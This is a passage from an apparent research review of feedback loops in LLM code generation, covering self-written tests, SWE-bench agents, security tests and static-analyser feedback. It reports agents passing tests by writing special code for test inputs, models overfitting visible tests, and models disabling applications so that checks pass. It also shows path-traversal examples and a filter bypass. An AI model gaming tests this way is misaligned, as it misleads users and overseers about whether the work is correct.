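Every model improved with the benchmark's tests but did worse with its own tests after a verdict, and worse still after the failure details. Claude lost 9.7 points, or 16 of the 164 tasks. A wrong verdict indicates only that there is a bug somewhere, so the model can reread its program and leave it unchanged. Wrong failure details also include an incorrect expected value, which the model may try to match.

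On HumanEval, 97.6% of the test inputs GPT-4o wrote were valid and 89.8% of its expected outputs were right. But a correct program fails if even one of its ten tests is wrong, and all ten were right for only 59% of the problems. If the errors had been spread at random, all ten would have been right for about 34% of the problems, so the errors must have clustered in certain problems, perhaps the ones that GPT-4o misread or could not work out without running code. Asking for 20 tests instead of ten lowered the share of problems whose tests were all correct to 48%.

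Faulty tests do the most harm when most of the programs are correct. Suppose a model writes correct programs for 88 of 100 problems, roughly GPT-4o's rate on HumanEval. If 41% of the test sets contain an error and these are spread evenly across correct and wrong programs, about 36 correct programs will fail a test. At most 12 wrong programs can fail one, so at least three in four failures are false alarms. Chen, Tao and colleagues found more false alarms than real bugs among the failures on HumanEval and MBPP. On LiveCodeBench, which is harder, more of the first programs were wrong, so a failure was more likely to indicate a real bug.

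Even on LiveCodeBench, only GPT-4o gained from a verdict, rising from 46.0% to 49.1%. After two rounds, Claude's score was unchanged and the two smaller models had lost one to two points. The trace raised all four models' scores by 0.5 to 1.6 points. Chen, Tao and colleagues conclude that traces are the better way to debug with self-written tests. The results support the more modest claim that traces do little harm. Traces leave out the part of the test most likely to be wrong, and the gains on all three benchmarks are small.

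In one of their cases, HumanEval/135, the task is to write a function, `can_arrange`, that returns the largest position at which a list element is smaller than the one before it, or -1 if there is none. GPT-4o's first program was correct, but one of its own tests expected 1 where the task description requires 4. Both numbers could come from a list such as 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, where the first drop is at position 1 and the last at position 4. When GPT-4o received the failure details, it abandoned its correct reading of the task and rewrote the program to match the test. When it received the trace instead, it worked through the blocks, found that they agreed with the task description, and kept the program.

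### Using tests to choose among programs

A wrong test does less damage if the model never revises its code to pass it. *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) has a model write many programs and many tests for the same task, then uses the tests only to pick a program. It groups programs that pass exactly the same tests and scores each group by multiplying the number of programs by the number of tests they pass. If eight programs pass the same 15 tests, their group scores 120. If ten other programs pass the same five tests, their group scores 50, so CodeT picks a program from the first group although the second is larger.

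A single wrong test hardly changes these scores, so the method can tolerate many errors as long as they differ. But if most of the programs and most of the tests share the same misreading of "even positions", the wrong group scores highest. Liang and colleagues make the same objection to another method that relies on agreement among candidates.

### Tests that accept wrong programs

A set of tests can also be correct but too small. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, which produced HumanEval+ and MBPP+, with about 80 and 35 times as many tests as the original benchmarks. Any program that passes the original tests but fails the extended ones is wrong, even though the original benchmark counted it as correct.

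On first attempts in the experiment by Chen, Tao and colleagues, GPT-4o passed the original tests on 91.5% of MBPP tasks and the extended tests on 76.5%. Pass rates fell by 13 to 16 percentage points across all four models, so about one in six programs that passed the original tests was wrong. The drop was four to six points on HumanEval, which had more tests per task to begin with.

A thin test suite inflates the score, and in a loop it also ends the retries too early, because a program that passes every visible test produces no failure message. *ConvCodeWorld* (Han, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) compared feedback from part of a test suite with feedback from all of it, running 21 models on a version of BigCodeBench that allows up to ten retry rounds. The full suites have 99% branch coverage, so they exercise nearly every path the code can take at an `if` or a loop. The partial suites leave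 some of the code untested. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each of five models solved within ten rounds.

| Model | No test feedback | Partial coverage | Full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 46.0 | 60.3 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4o | 50.8 | 60.5 | 67.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45.4 | 56.2 | 64.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 41.6 | 45.5 | 46.1 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 21.8 | 22.9 | 23.0 |

For the three strongest models in the table, partial coverage produced 56% to 58% of the gain from full coverage. The two weaker models gained little from either, since more tests help only a model that can interpret their output. They did better when GPT-4o restated the test output in plain words, as a user without programming expertise would. With that help, DeepSeek-Coder solved 50.4% of the tasks with partial coverage and 56.6% with full coverage.

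Full coverage did better in this experiment partly because of how the programs were graded. The full suite is the benchmark's own, so a model with full coverage could see every test it had to pass, as in Arimbur's set-up. With partial coverage, it had to get some behaviour right without seeing the tests for it.

Full line coverage also doesn't guarantee that tests will catch a wrong program. The one visible test of the odd-numbers function, with the list 5, 8, 7, 1, runs the function's only line and so achieves full line coverage, but the wrong program `sum(lst[::2])` also passes it. No amount of functional testing shows that a program is safe from attack, or that a repair changed no more code than necessary.

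### Planting bugs to test the tests

Mutation testing measures directly whether tests catch mistakes. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate change, such as `+` in place of `-`, and runs the tests on every mutant. The tests catch a mutant if at least one of them fails. If they all pass, the mutant survives, and its change shows what the tests fail to check. In the odd-numbers exercise, a mutant that drops the check for odd numbers survives the test with the list 5, 8, 7, 1. A second test, which expects 0 for the list 30, 13, 24, 321, catches it.

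Ravi, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026), in *LLMLOOP*, built this step into a loop for Java programs. Their system first has the model fix compile errors, then failures on the example tests that come with the task, then warnings from a tool that checks code without running it. After that, the model writes its own tests, and when one fails, the model decides whether to change the program or the test. Once all the tests pass, a mutation tool plants bugs in the program, and the model writes new tests to catch any that the existing tests missed.

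Ravi and colleagues ran the system ten times on 164 HumanEval tasks translated into Java, using GPT-4o-mini and grading with hidden tests. Without any loop, the model solved 117.5 tasks on average. Fixing compile errors added 7.8, and the example tests added another 5.1. Tests the model wrote itself, including the mutation step, added only 2.0, less than the run-to-run standard deviation of about three tasks. They did not measure the quality of the tests, so the experiment does not show whether the mutation step improved them.

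The mutants are variations on the model's own program, which limits what self-written tests could add. If the model misread the task, tests that record its program's wrong behaviour will catch every mutant and still accept the wrong program. The tests that Ravi and colleagues generated with EvoSuite have the same problem. EvoSuite, an older tool, takes its expected outputs from what the program already does, so the tests pass by construction. They can detect later changes but cannot reveal an existing bug, and they added almost nothing to the score.

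Mutation feedback helps make tests stricter. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) gives an example in which a model's tests caught 53% of the mutants, and four more rounds of plain prompting did not improve the tests. When given reports on the surviving mutants, the model reached 100% in two rounds. *SWE Atlas* (2026) uses planted bugs to grade the tests that coding agents write, and finds that better models write fewer tests and aim them more precisely at the gaps.

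### Agents on real repositories

The experiments above used short functions. In a real project, the code spans many files, and the request is often an issue (a bug report or feature request written in ordinary prose). SWE-bench collects issues from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. An agent receives an issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. Hidden tests then grade the patch. Some of them fail on the old code and must pass on the new code, and these define what counts as a fix. Others passed on the old code and must still pass. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 of these tasks that human reviewers screened.

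In *TDFlow*, Han, Maddikayala and colleagues gave their agents the tests that SWE-bench uses to score patches and normally hides. GPT-5 proposed a patch, ran the tests, examined each failing test separately with a debugger, and used the reports to write a new patch, repeating this for up to ten rounds. It solved 94.3% of SWE-bench Verified. When Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the tests from the issue instead, the same system solved 68.0%. The system could not run 45 of the 500 tasks (9%), so the 94.3% must exclude them.

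Han, Maddikayala and colleagues also looked at the tasks for which all of Claude's tests were valid, meaning that they failed on the old code and passed on the official fix. The system solved 93.3% of these, almost the same rate as with the human-written tests. Han and colleagues conclude that agents can already fix such issues and that the remaining difficulty is writing the tests. This goes a little too far, because a model is more likely to write valid tests for clear and simple issues, which are also easier to fix.

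Three engineers read the records of 800 runs with human-written tests, on this benchmark and a smaller one. They found seven runs, fewer than 1%, in which the agents had passed the tests without doing the task, for example by writing special code for the test's input. The system had blocked changes to the test files.

*ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) ran a better-controlled comparison that kept the same repairing model and changed only the source of the tests. One agent writes a test from the issue, without seeing any patch. A script accepts the test only if it fails on the old code, then locks it against edits. A second agent writes a patch and can revise it up to five times while the test fails. The loop submits the patch as soon as the test passes. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs. SWE-bench Pro is a newer and harder benchmark of the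 same type.

| Tests in the loop | Qwen 3.5 35B, Verified | GPT-5.6, Verified | GPT-5.6, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2 | 81.5 | 61.6 |
| Written by Qwen | 57.3 | not run | not run |
| Written by GPT-5.6 | 65.3 | 85.7 | 62.3 |
| The deciding tests | 69.4 | 89.7 | 73.4 |

Qwen did worse with its own tests than with none, and better with tests from the stronger model. Only 22.2% of Qwen's tests on SWE-bench Verified were valid, against 87.8% of GPT-5.6's. The script's check could not filter out the invalid ones, because a test with a wrong expectation usually fails on the old code, just as a valid test does. When Tao and colleagues trained Qwen to write tests, the valid share rose to 62.2%, and the untrained repair agent solved 64.1% of the tasks using these tests.

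A good test finds a case that the patch does not handle. One issue in Django, a web framework, required the code to reject an argument of the wrong type. The first patch checked the type only if the argument was non-empty, so the code accepted an empty list. The generated test called the code with an empty list and failed, and the agent changed the condition to cover that case.

On SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6's tests raised the score by 0.7 points, while the deciding tests raised it by 11.8. Tao and colleagues suggest that Pro's issues require more separate behaviours. Issues there average 14.4 deciding tests, compared with 3.0 in SWE-bench Verified, while the agent writes one set of tests aimed at a single behaviour. They acknowledge that other differences between the benchmarks could explain the gap. They also did not compare the loop with an equal budget of fresh attempts, so feedback may not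 account for all of the roughly four-point gains.

### What the deciding tests tell an agent

A deciding test is useful partly because it states the requirement. In *ORACLE-SWE*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave agents one of five kinds of correct information about each task, such as the place in the code that needed editing or the functions that the fix should call. The deciding tests helped most on all three benchmarks. Replacing the body of the tests with a plain-language summary, with no code or expected values, reduced the benefit by only 4%, so most of the benefit came from learning what the fix should do. The experiment by Ben Sghaier and colleagues on short functions also supports this, since the text of the tests helped their models without any failure messages.

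Agents seldom write tests that contain all of that information. Li, Jin and colleagues found that 20.5% of agent-written tests fully reproduced the issue, 55.5% missed some cases, and 12.5% did not reproduce it at all. In the remaining 11.5%, the agent could not work out how to run the project. *REAgent* (2026) reports that plain prompting produced correct tests 13% of the time on average, and that its own method raised this to 23–46%. GPT-5.6's 87.8% shows that results depend heavily on the model.

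A patch that passes generated tests may still be wrong. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) ran such tests on patches that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written for 449 tasks. Of the 229 patches that passed, 50 (21.8%) failed the benchmark's tests. With GPT-4o the share was 33.0%.

When agents are free to ignore their own tests, the tests seem to matter much less. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,000 runs of six models on SWE-bench Verified, using a simple agent that leaves testing up to the model. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote new test files for 83.6% of the tasks and solved 74.4%. GPT-5.2 wrote them for 2.4% and solved 71.8%. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved only 63.4%.

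Comparing different models cannot show what the tests contributed, so the researchers also changed the instructions. When told to write tests, GPT-5.2 solved 359 of the 500 tasks, the same number as before, though it gained 27 tasks and lost 27 others. Gemini 3 Pro solved five fewer with the same instruction. When told not to write tests, Kimi solved 13 fewer tasks and DeepSeek v3.2 solved nine fewer, while Kimi's input tokens fell by 49%. None of the four differences is statistically significant, but the interval for Kimi runs from a loss of 6.4 points to a gain of 1.2, so a real loss is possible. Each condition ran only once, and agents that wrote no new tests could still run the project's existing ones.

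The contents of the files help explain why the files mattered so little. In all five models that wrote enough of them to analyse, print statements outnumbered assertions, usually by at least three to one. The agents mostly used the files to see what the code did, and a printed value, like a trace, contains no expected output that could be wrong. In Tao and colleagues' set-up, the test determines when the loop stops and sets the target for every revision, so a bad test can do more damage.

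### When the benchmark's tests are wrong

Some ground-truth tests on real repositories are too lax to catch every wrong patch. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests to SWE-bench, and many agents' scores fell. The leading agent on the smaller Lite version dropped from 48.3% to 46.3%. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) cites an analysis which found that wrong patches that passed the tests had raised reported scores by 6.2 points on average.

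Other tests are too strict. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful measure, partly because many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions, as Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Li, Jin and colleagues describe the usual problem as a vague issue combined with a test that demands something the issue does not clearly ask for, such as a particular name or the exact wording of an error message.

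An agent that sees the test can meet such a demand by copying the detail, but an agent that works from the issue alone can meet it only by luck. Some of the 26-point gap between the two versions of TDFlow is therefore probably due to information missing from the issues, not weakness at writing tests. An overly strict test in the loop also rejects working code, as GPT-4o's wrong test for `can_arrange` did, and the agent has to keep changing its patch until it matches the test.

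## Security tests as feedback

Functional tests call a program the way its intended users would, so a program can pass all of them and still let a stranger read private files. A security test attacks the program and checks whether the attack worked. Like any other test, it either passes or fails, so a script can return failures to the model in the same loop.

### How a security test works

Suppose the task is a function that takes the name of a report and returns its text from the folder `reports`. A model might write this:

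```python
def read_report(name):
    return open("reports/" + name).read()
```

The function works for every ordinary name. But two dots in a file path mean "the folder above", so the name `../secret.txt` leads out of `reports` to a file that the user should never see. Programmers call this attack path traversal. A security test carries it out and inspects the result:

```python
def test_path_traversal():
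    # secret.txt lies one folder above reports/
    # and contains the word "classified"
    try:
        result = read_report("../secret.txt")
    except (ValueError, OSError):
        return    # refusing the request is fine
    assert "classified" not in result
```

The function above returns the secret, so the test fails. A good repair works out the full path first and refuses anything outside the folder:

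```python
from pathlib import Path

def read_report(name):
    folder = Path("reports").resolve()
    path = (folder / name).resolve()
    if not path.is_relative_to(folder):
        raise ValueError("outside the reports folder")
    return path.read_text()
```

A script can test a whole web application by starting it and attacking it over the network. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), each attack targets one type of weakness, so a successful attack confirms that the program has it. A failed attack is weaker evidence that the weakness is absent, because a slightly different attack might succeed.

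Researchers sort these weaknesses with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. Each category is a type of mistake with a number, a description and usually some advice on avoiding it. Path traversal is CWE-22, and SQL injection, in which an attacker's input becomes part of a database command, is CWE-89. Benchmarks use these numbers to label their tasks.

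### Why the same program must pass both kinds of test

A function that always returns an empty string would pass the path traversal test, so a security score by itself rewards programs that do nothing. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of securing generated code on 84 web applications from the BaxBench benchmark. One method returned warnings from a code-checking tool to the model. With two Qwen models, attacks had succeeded against 26% and 33% of the original applications. After the revisions, no attacks succeeded, but none of the applications worked either. The models had changed the network address on which each application listened, so neither the tests nor the attacks could reach it.

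Working programs are often insecure. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, Al Mamun and Uddin (2026) used CWEval, a benchmark of 119 tasks in five programming languages with both functional and security tests. Of the programs by four open-weight models that passed the functional tests, 29.2% failed the security tests. One task was to store text from a user in the header of a web response. One model's first program accepted line breaks, which let an attacker add header lines. When the prompt also described likely weaknesses, the model's program blocked line breaks but allowed only a single language code in the language header, so it rejected a normal list such as `en-US, en;q=0.9`.

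The useful measure is the correct-and-secure rate, the share of programs that pass both the functional and security tests. A method can raise the security score while lowering this rate.

### The SecTDD experiment

*Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, August 2026) presents SecTDD, the most careful study of security tests in a feedback loop. It distinguishes between using security tests to show the model what to guard against before it writes code and using them to show it what went wrong afterwards.

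The experiment has 31 Python tasks from three benchmarks, nine from CWEval and eleven each from SALLM and CodeGuard+. The tasks cover 16 CWE categories. Liang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash and four Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, in nine combinations of benchmark and model. They ran every condition five times, for 2,705 runs in all.

Each task has visible and hidden tests, and both groups include functional and security tests. The researchers split the tests by type of behaviour or attack, so a hidden test may check for the same weakness as a visible test but use a different encoding or a more deeply nested input. For the SALLM and CodeGuard+ tasks, they checked the tests against a secure program, which had to pass all of them, and a vulnerable version of it, which had to work but fail at least one security test. Three doctoral students then reviewed each set of tests.

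The simplest condition gives the model only the task description. Another adds all the visible tests to the first prompt. In the retry conditions, the model revises a failed draft up to twice, using either raw logs or structured feedback. Raw logs contain the output of every failed test. Structured feedback reports at most two failures per round, with security failures first, and describes the property each test checks.

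The retry conditions start from the same draft, byte for byte, as the condition they are compared with. If each method wrote its own first draft, one could seem better at repair only because its draft happened to be better.

### Showing the tests before the model writes

With the visible tests in the first prompt, the correct-and-secure rate on the hidden tests rose in seven of the nine combinations and fell in two. The average gain across all nine was 19.3 percentage points. The largest was on CWEval, where Qwen3-32B's rate rose from 22.2% to 73.3%. Task descriptions seldom mention attacks, and a test that carries one out gives the model a concrete example of what to prevent.

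Both declines were small. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B fell from 45.5% to 41.8% on SALLM, a difference of two runs out of 55, and DeepSeek fell from 89.1% to 81.8% on CodeGuard+, a difference of four. The 7B model's share of secure programs dropped more, from 74.5% to 56.4%, but it also wrote more working programs, which kept its overall decline small. Liang and colleagues suggest that test code can make a model focus on particular values instead of the written requirements.

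A general reminder to write secure code was a poor substitute for showing the model the tests. On CWEval, the reminder raised the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 28.9% to 44.4% but lowered Qwen3-32B from 22.2% to 11.1%. Showing only the functional tests helped all three models on that benchmark, though less than showing the full set of tests.

### Returning the failures afterwards

The table counts drafts by outcome. Repaired drafts failed the hidden tests at first but passed all of them after revision, while broken drafts passed all of them at first but failed after revision.

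| Feedback | Drafts | Drafts that failed a visible test | Repaired | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logs | 465 | 252 | 83 | 3 |
| Structured feedback | 465 | 252 | 80 | 0 |
| Structured feedback, with the tests also in the first prompt | 330 | 47 | 18 | 0 |

Structured feedback and raw logs performed equally well overall, each producing a net gain of 80 programs. In a direct comparison, each did better than the other in six runs, and they tied in the remaining 453. In one path traversal task, the raw logs led to a correct and secure program after one revision. Structured feedback, which listed security failures first, led to a program that blocked the attack but could no longer delete files in nested folders.

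Structured feedback also turned eight working but insecure programs into programs that no longer worked. The count of broken drafts, which was zero, excludes these eight because they had already failed the security tests.

The net gain of 80 programs out of 465 drafts is about 17 percentage points. Showing the model the tests at the start gave a similar gain with a single call, whereas retrying took about 0.8 extra calls per draft. Retrying added less when the model had already seen the tests, because few of those drafts failed a visible test.

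The number of repairs also depended on how many drafts failed. On CWEval, 113 of 135 drafts failed a visible test, and structured feedback repaired 44 of them. On CodeGuard+, only 21 of 110 drafts failed a visible test, and structured feedback repaired four. A pilot on CodeGuard+ had shown large gains, but the researchers had picked its three tasks because drafts failed on them. They left the pilot out of the main results and used all eleven tasks that met their quality checks.

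None of the differences in SecTDD is statistically significant after adjustment for multiple comparisons; the smallest adjusted p-value is 0.125. The 2,705 runs are repeated attempts at only 31 tasks, and attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so the statistical tests treat each task as one observation. Because the drafts were identical, it is clear that the revisions repaired these programs, but not how large the effect would be on other tasks.

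SecTDD also had no fresh-sampling condition, so it leaves open whether repairing an insecure draft beats writing a new one with the same budget.

### Passing every visible test

Liang and colleagues define the test-feedback overfitting rate as the share of programs that fail a hidden test among those that pass every visible one.

| Condition | Programs that passed every visible test | Of these, failed a hidden test | Overfitting rate |
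|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 213 | 12 | 5.6% |
| Tests in the first prompt | 389 | 73 | 18.8% |
| Raw logs | 360 | 49 | 13.6% |
| Structured feedback | 360 | 50 | 13.9% |

The rate can rise while the method improves. With the tests in the first prompt, 316 programs passed everything, compared with 201 from the description alone. Passing the visible tests became weaker evidence because the model had seen those tests when it wrote the program.

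The loop never revises a draft that passes the visible tests, so the 213 programs in the first row also appear unchanged in the last two. Subtracting them leaves the programs that passed only after feedback. With structured feedback there were 147 of these, and 38 (26%) failed a hidden test, more than four times the rate for programs that passed without feedback. Part of the difference is that drafts that fail tend to come from harder tasks, but a revision can also block the attack in the visible test without fixing the weakness.

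The report function shows how. Instead of checking the full path, a model could repair it by deleting every `../` from the name:

```python
def read_report(name):
    return open("reports/" + name.replace("../", "")).read()
```

The visible test now passes, because `../secret.txt` becomes `secret.txt` and no such file exists in `reports`. But an attacker can send `....//secret.txt`. Deleting the `../` in the middle leaves `../secret.txt`, and the function returns the secret again.

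Extra rounds cannot correct this. Without a failed visible test there is no message to return to the model, so a limit of two revisions and a limit of two hundred give the same program. In SecTDD, DeepSeek wrote 55 programs for CodeGuard+ with the tests in the first prompt, and every one passed the visible tests. The loop therefore made no revisions, although ten of the programs failed a hidden test. Five of those worked but were insecure, and five were secure but did not work. (The paper's text counts five failures, but its own pass rates imply ten.)

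A test with a different attack would restart the loop. As with functional tests, broader coverage helps more at this point than allowing more retries. Liang and colleagues suggest using mutation testing and randomly varied inputs to find the missing attacks.

### When the model writes the security tests

Most programmers have no security tests ready, so Al Mamun and Uddin had the model write them. Their system, SecGent, retrieves the five CWE entries most relevant to the task. The model writes one functional test and one security test before any code exists, and the system locks both tests. The model then writes the program from a separate prompt that includes the CWE entries but not the tests. After a failure, the model may propose up to two repairs. The system accepts a repair only if a failing test now passes and no test that passed before now fails.

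With five models and five programs for each CWEval task, the system accepted 291 repairs. By the benchmark's own tests, 71 made a program correct and secure, and 11 made a program that had been both incorrect, insecure, or both. The retries raised the correct-and-secure rate from 89.4% to 92.1% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 72.3% to 77.1% for Google's Gemma 4.

Most of this gain was in correctness. Of the 71 improved programs, 66 had failed the functional tests beforehand, often because they did not compile or rejected valid input. In SecTDD, by contrast, half of the 80 repairs made a working program secure. The difference probably comes from the first prompt. SecGent's first prompt described the likely weaknesses, so many drafts were secure but too strict, while SecTDD's drafts were based on the task description alone.

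Wrong tests caused most of the damage. One task was to produce the output of `ls -l`, which lists a folder's contents. A generated test required the list to include the folder's own name, but the command doesn't print that name. The repair added a made-up entry with that name. Both generated tests then passed, so the system replaced a correct program with a wrong one. Some security tests were also wrong, including one that expected ten bytes of content from a five-byte buffer.

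Better test generation can reduce such errors. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) describes a system that automatically builds attacks on web applications. A manual audit of 71 of these attacks found only one unsound.

### Asking for improvements without any evidence

A failed security test shows the model a fault to fix, and the loop can stop once the code passes. Many people work without such tests, pasting code into a model and repeatedly asking for a better version.

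In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) had GPT-4o repeatedly revise ten C and Java programs that several tools and expert reviewers had found free of vulnerabilities. For ten rounds, they asked for faster code, more features, better security, or just "better" code, without giving the model test results or tool reports. After each round, they looked for vulnerabilities with analysis tools and by hand.

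The abstract reports 37.6% more critical vulnerabilities after five rounds, but the body of the paper neither repeats this figure nor gives its baseline. The baseline cannot be the starting programs, because they had none. In the body's counts, programs averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities at first, 4.7 in rounds three to seven, and 6.2 in the last three rounds. Requests for features led to 158 vulnerabilities in total, and requests for security led to 38. In one case, the model responded to a request for speed by removing the bounds checks from a memory function in the first round.

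The programs started with no known vulnerabilities, so the experiment could only show their security staying the same or getting worse. Added features also mean more code in which something can go wrong, and vulnerability counts rose with complexity. Still, even the prompts about security led to new faults. Cryptographic errors were the most common type, making up about a fifth of them. When code is already secure, a request to improve its security still pushes the model to change something.

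Repeated revision may be less harmful when a tool checks each round. In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, Agyekum (2026) studied a loop that returned errors from automatic checkers to a model repairing files that define cloud servers and networks. Some security checks that had passed failed after a repair, but most of these apparent regressions came from how the checks handle files that define several resources. In the standard set-up, 36.6% of the regressions went away after an average of 1.2 further rounds. Agyekum recommends stopping after the third round.

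### Warnings from tools that do not run the code

Static analysers inspect code without running it. Most compare the code with a list of suspicious patterns, such as a database command assembled from pieces of text. Because they need no test inputs, they are the easiest way to get security feedback. A warning also gives the type of weakness and the line, whereas an executed test shows only that an attack worked, and the model has to find the cause.

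Precise feedback helps with repair. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2026), in *Helping LLMs improve code generation using feedback from testing and static analysis*, gave four open models up to six rounds to repair faulty C programs. With failed tests as feedback, the best model repaired 59% of the incorrect programs. With warnings from Meta's analyser Infer, it removed 89% of the flagged faults. The comparison is uneven, since Infer had flagged only 44 faults, mostly simple memory errors, and the researchers judged the repairs by running Infer again. But the warnings gave the models information they lacked. When asked to find the faults themselves, the models either missed nearly all of them or raised many false alarms.

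Reflexion is a prompting method that keeps all earlier attempts and their faults in the prompt. *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (Datta, Aljohani and Do, November 2025) applied it to 1,404 programming tasks in eight languages. After each attempt, a static rule set called the Insecure Code Detector checked for known weaknesses, and the next prompt listed its findings. Averaged over five models, the share of programs without a finding rose from 70.74% to 79.43% in three rounds, with gains of 6.00, 1.66 and 1.03 percentage points. The rounds reduced the number of flagged programs by about 21%, 7% and 5% respectively, a decline much like the one in functional repair.

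These numbers are weak evidence that the programs are safe to use. The same detector supplied the feedback and graded the result, and nobody tested whether the programs still worked. Datta and colleagues also counted incomplete code and answers in prose as insecure, so some of the gain may come from replies that merely became complete programs. The loop also revised programs in which the detector had found no problems, and in the later rounds 1% to 2% of all programs went from secure to insecure.

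Results can change a great deal when an independent tool grades the programs. In *Can LLMs Patch Security Issues?* (2023), Alrashedy, Aljasser and colleagues had GPT-4 write 470 Python programs and then revise them. In one condition, they only asked the model to find and fix security problems. In another, they gave it a report from the analyser Bandit. The table shows the percentage of programs that Bandit and a second analyser, CodeQL, flagged.

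| Grader | First programs | Model asked to find and fix problems | Model given Bandit's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 40.2 | 25.1 | 9.3 |
| CodeQL | 17.9 | 9.6 | 9.1 |

Measured with Bandit, giving the model Bandit's own report worked far better than the plain request, but measured with CodeQL, it was only half a point better. The model had mostly learned from the report which patterns Bandit looks for.

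Lunghi and colleagues found the same gap when the grader was not an analyser. On RiskyPy, a benchmark of tasks chosen because analysers flag their solutions, feedback from analysers raised the share of working programs without warnings in all 12 comparisons. The benchmark's own judge, a language model, found a significant security gain in only two. Neither the judge nor people are fully reliable on this question. Two experts who labelled 50 of the programs agreed on only 66% of them.

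The best results came from DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on RiskyPy. Lunghi and colleagues ran an analyser after every line the model wrote, deleted any line it flagged, and added the warning to the prompt. This raised the correct-and-secure rate from 52.5% to 64.4% and used 1.7 times as many tokens as writing the program once. Asking the model to criticise its own code, with no analyser, reached almost the same rate, 63.5%, but used 18 times the tokens. Neither Qwen model improved significantly with any method.

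On other tasks, the warnings were missing or wrong. In SecEvalPlus, a benchmark with executable security tests, between 62% and 87% of the working programs failed at least one security test, depending on the model. The analysers flagged at most 5.6% of those insecure programs. A rule can find a dangerous function call, but it has no pattern to match when a permission check is missing. The flaw in the reports folder example also depends on how the function handles certain names when it runs.

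On BaxBench, the most common analyser warning conflicted with the task. The warning was against the setting that let applications accept outside connections, which the task required. The models removed this setting in 79 of 83 cases, even though the prompt told them to put the task first. DeepSeek's correct-and-secure rate fell from 38.9% to 28.6%. A functional test would have caught the failure immediately, because the applications could no longer answer any request.

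The main difference between the signals is that security tests measure what the program does, while an analyser looks for patterns in its code. An analyser's warning disappears when the pattern does, whether the model fixed the program, broke it or rewrote the flaw in a form that the rule doesn't cover. A security test stops failing only when its attack stops working, and a functional test run alongside it catches a program that passes by doing nothing. Security tests can still miss other attacks, as the hidden tests in SecTDD showed.

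The case for analyser loops is weaker still when every technique gets the same number of model calls. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed 628 studies of code quality and reran ten of the techniques on such an equal budget. Kadam compared the analyser loop with writing several programs and choosing one by a ranking that gave weight to the analyser's findings. The loop did better only on the number of warnings, which it is designed to reduce. In the reviewed studies, analyser loops preserved correctness mainly when they also ran tests, or a similar check, before accepting a revision.

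## Retries on single requests and on conversations of several requests

The loops described so far handle a single request. People who program with a model usually make several, because they want another feature, tidier code or something different from what they first asked for. A failed test may then involve any of these requests, or a conflict between two of them, and the program to repair may contain code that the model wrote for a different purpose. Retrying could be less effective in these conversations.

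### One request split into three

Rawal and colleagues released MT-Sec, a benchmark of three-request conversations, in October 2025. Each conversation ends at the same task as a corresponding single request, so results on the two can be compared. They had a language model rewrite each of 792 single requests from SecCodePLT and BaxBench in three ways, which gave 2,376 conversations in six programming languages, covering 27 types of security weakness.

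In an expansion conversation, the user asks for a supporting function, then for another piece that builds on it, and finally for the original function. In an editing conversation, the user asks for a related function, then for a change to it, and in the last turn for the original function instead. In a refactoring conversation, the user makes the original request first, then twice asks the model to reorganise the code without changing what it does. A script checked that each conversation still mentioned the function's name, arguments, return type and required errors, and security experts then reviewed the conversations. The original functional and security tests could therefore grade the final program of every conversation.

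The table shows the correct-and-secure rate, in percent, without feedback from tests. Aider is an open-source coding agent that edits files on the model's instructions.

| Model | Single request | Expansion | Editing | Refactoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 in Aider | 53.0 | 25.7 | 38.8 | 43.0 |
| GPT-5 alone | 51.4 | 34.9 | 40.0 | 44.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.9 | 30.8 | 41.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-4o | 42.7 | 26.7 | 29.4 | 35.6 |
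| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 36.2 | 25.6 | 29.2 | 33.5 |

GPT-5 in Aider lost more than half of its successes on expansion conversations. The paper's headline drop of 20 to 27 points applies to expansion conversations, and mostly to agents. Averaged over all three kinds of conversation, GPT-5 in Aider lost 17 points and GPT-5 alone lost 12. An earlier workshop version by Rawal and colleagues, which covered 30 models instead of 32, reported a drop of 15 to 20 points.

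The refactoring column is the most surprising. Its first turn already contains the whole task, so the model should do about as well on that turn as on the single request. After two requests for tidier code, the success rate of GPT-5 in Aider fell by ten points, or nearly a fifth.

Aider raised GPT-5's score slightly on single requests and lowered it in every kind of conversation. Rawal and colleagues trace the agents' failures to edits that did not apply, tool errors, and confusion about which file to change, and these problems compound over several turns.

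### Why the conversations are harder

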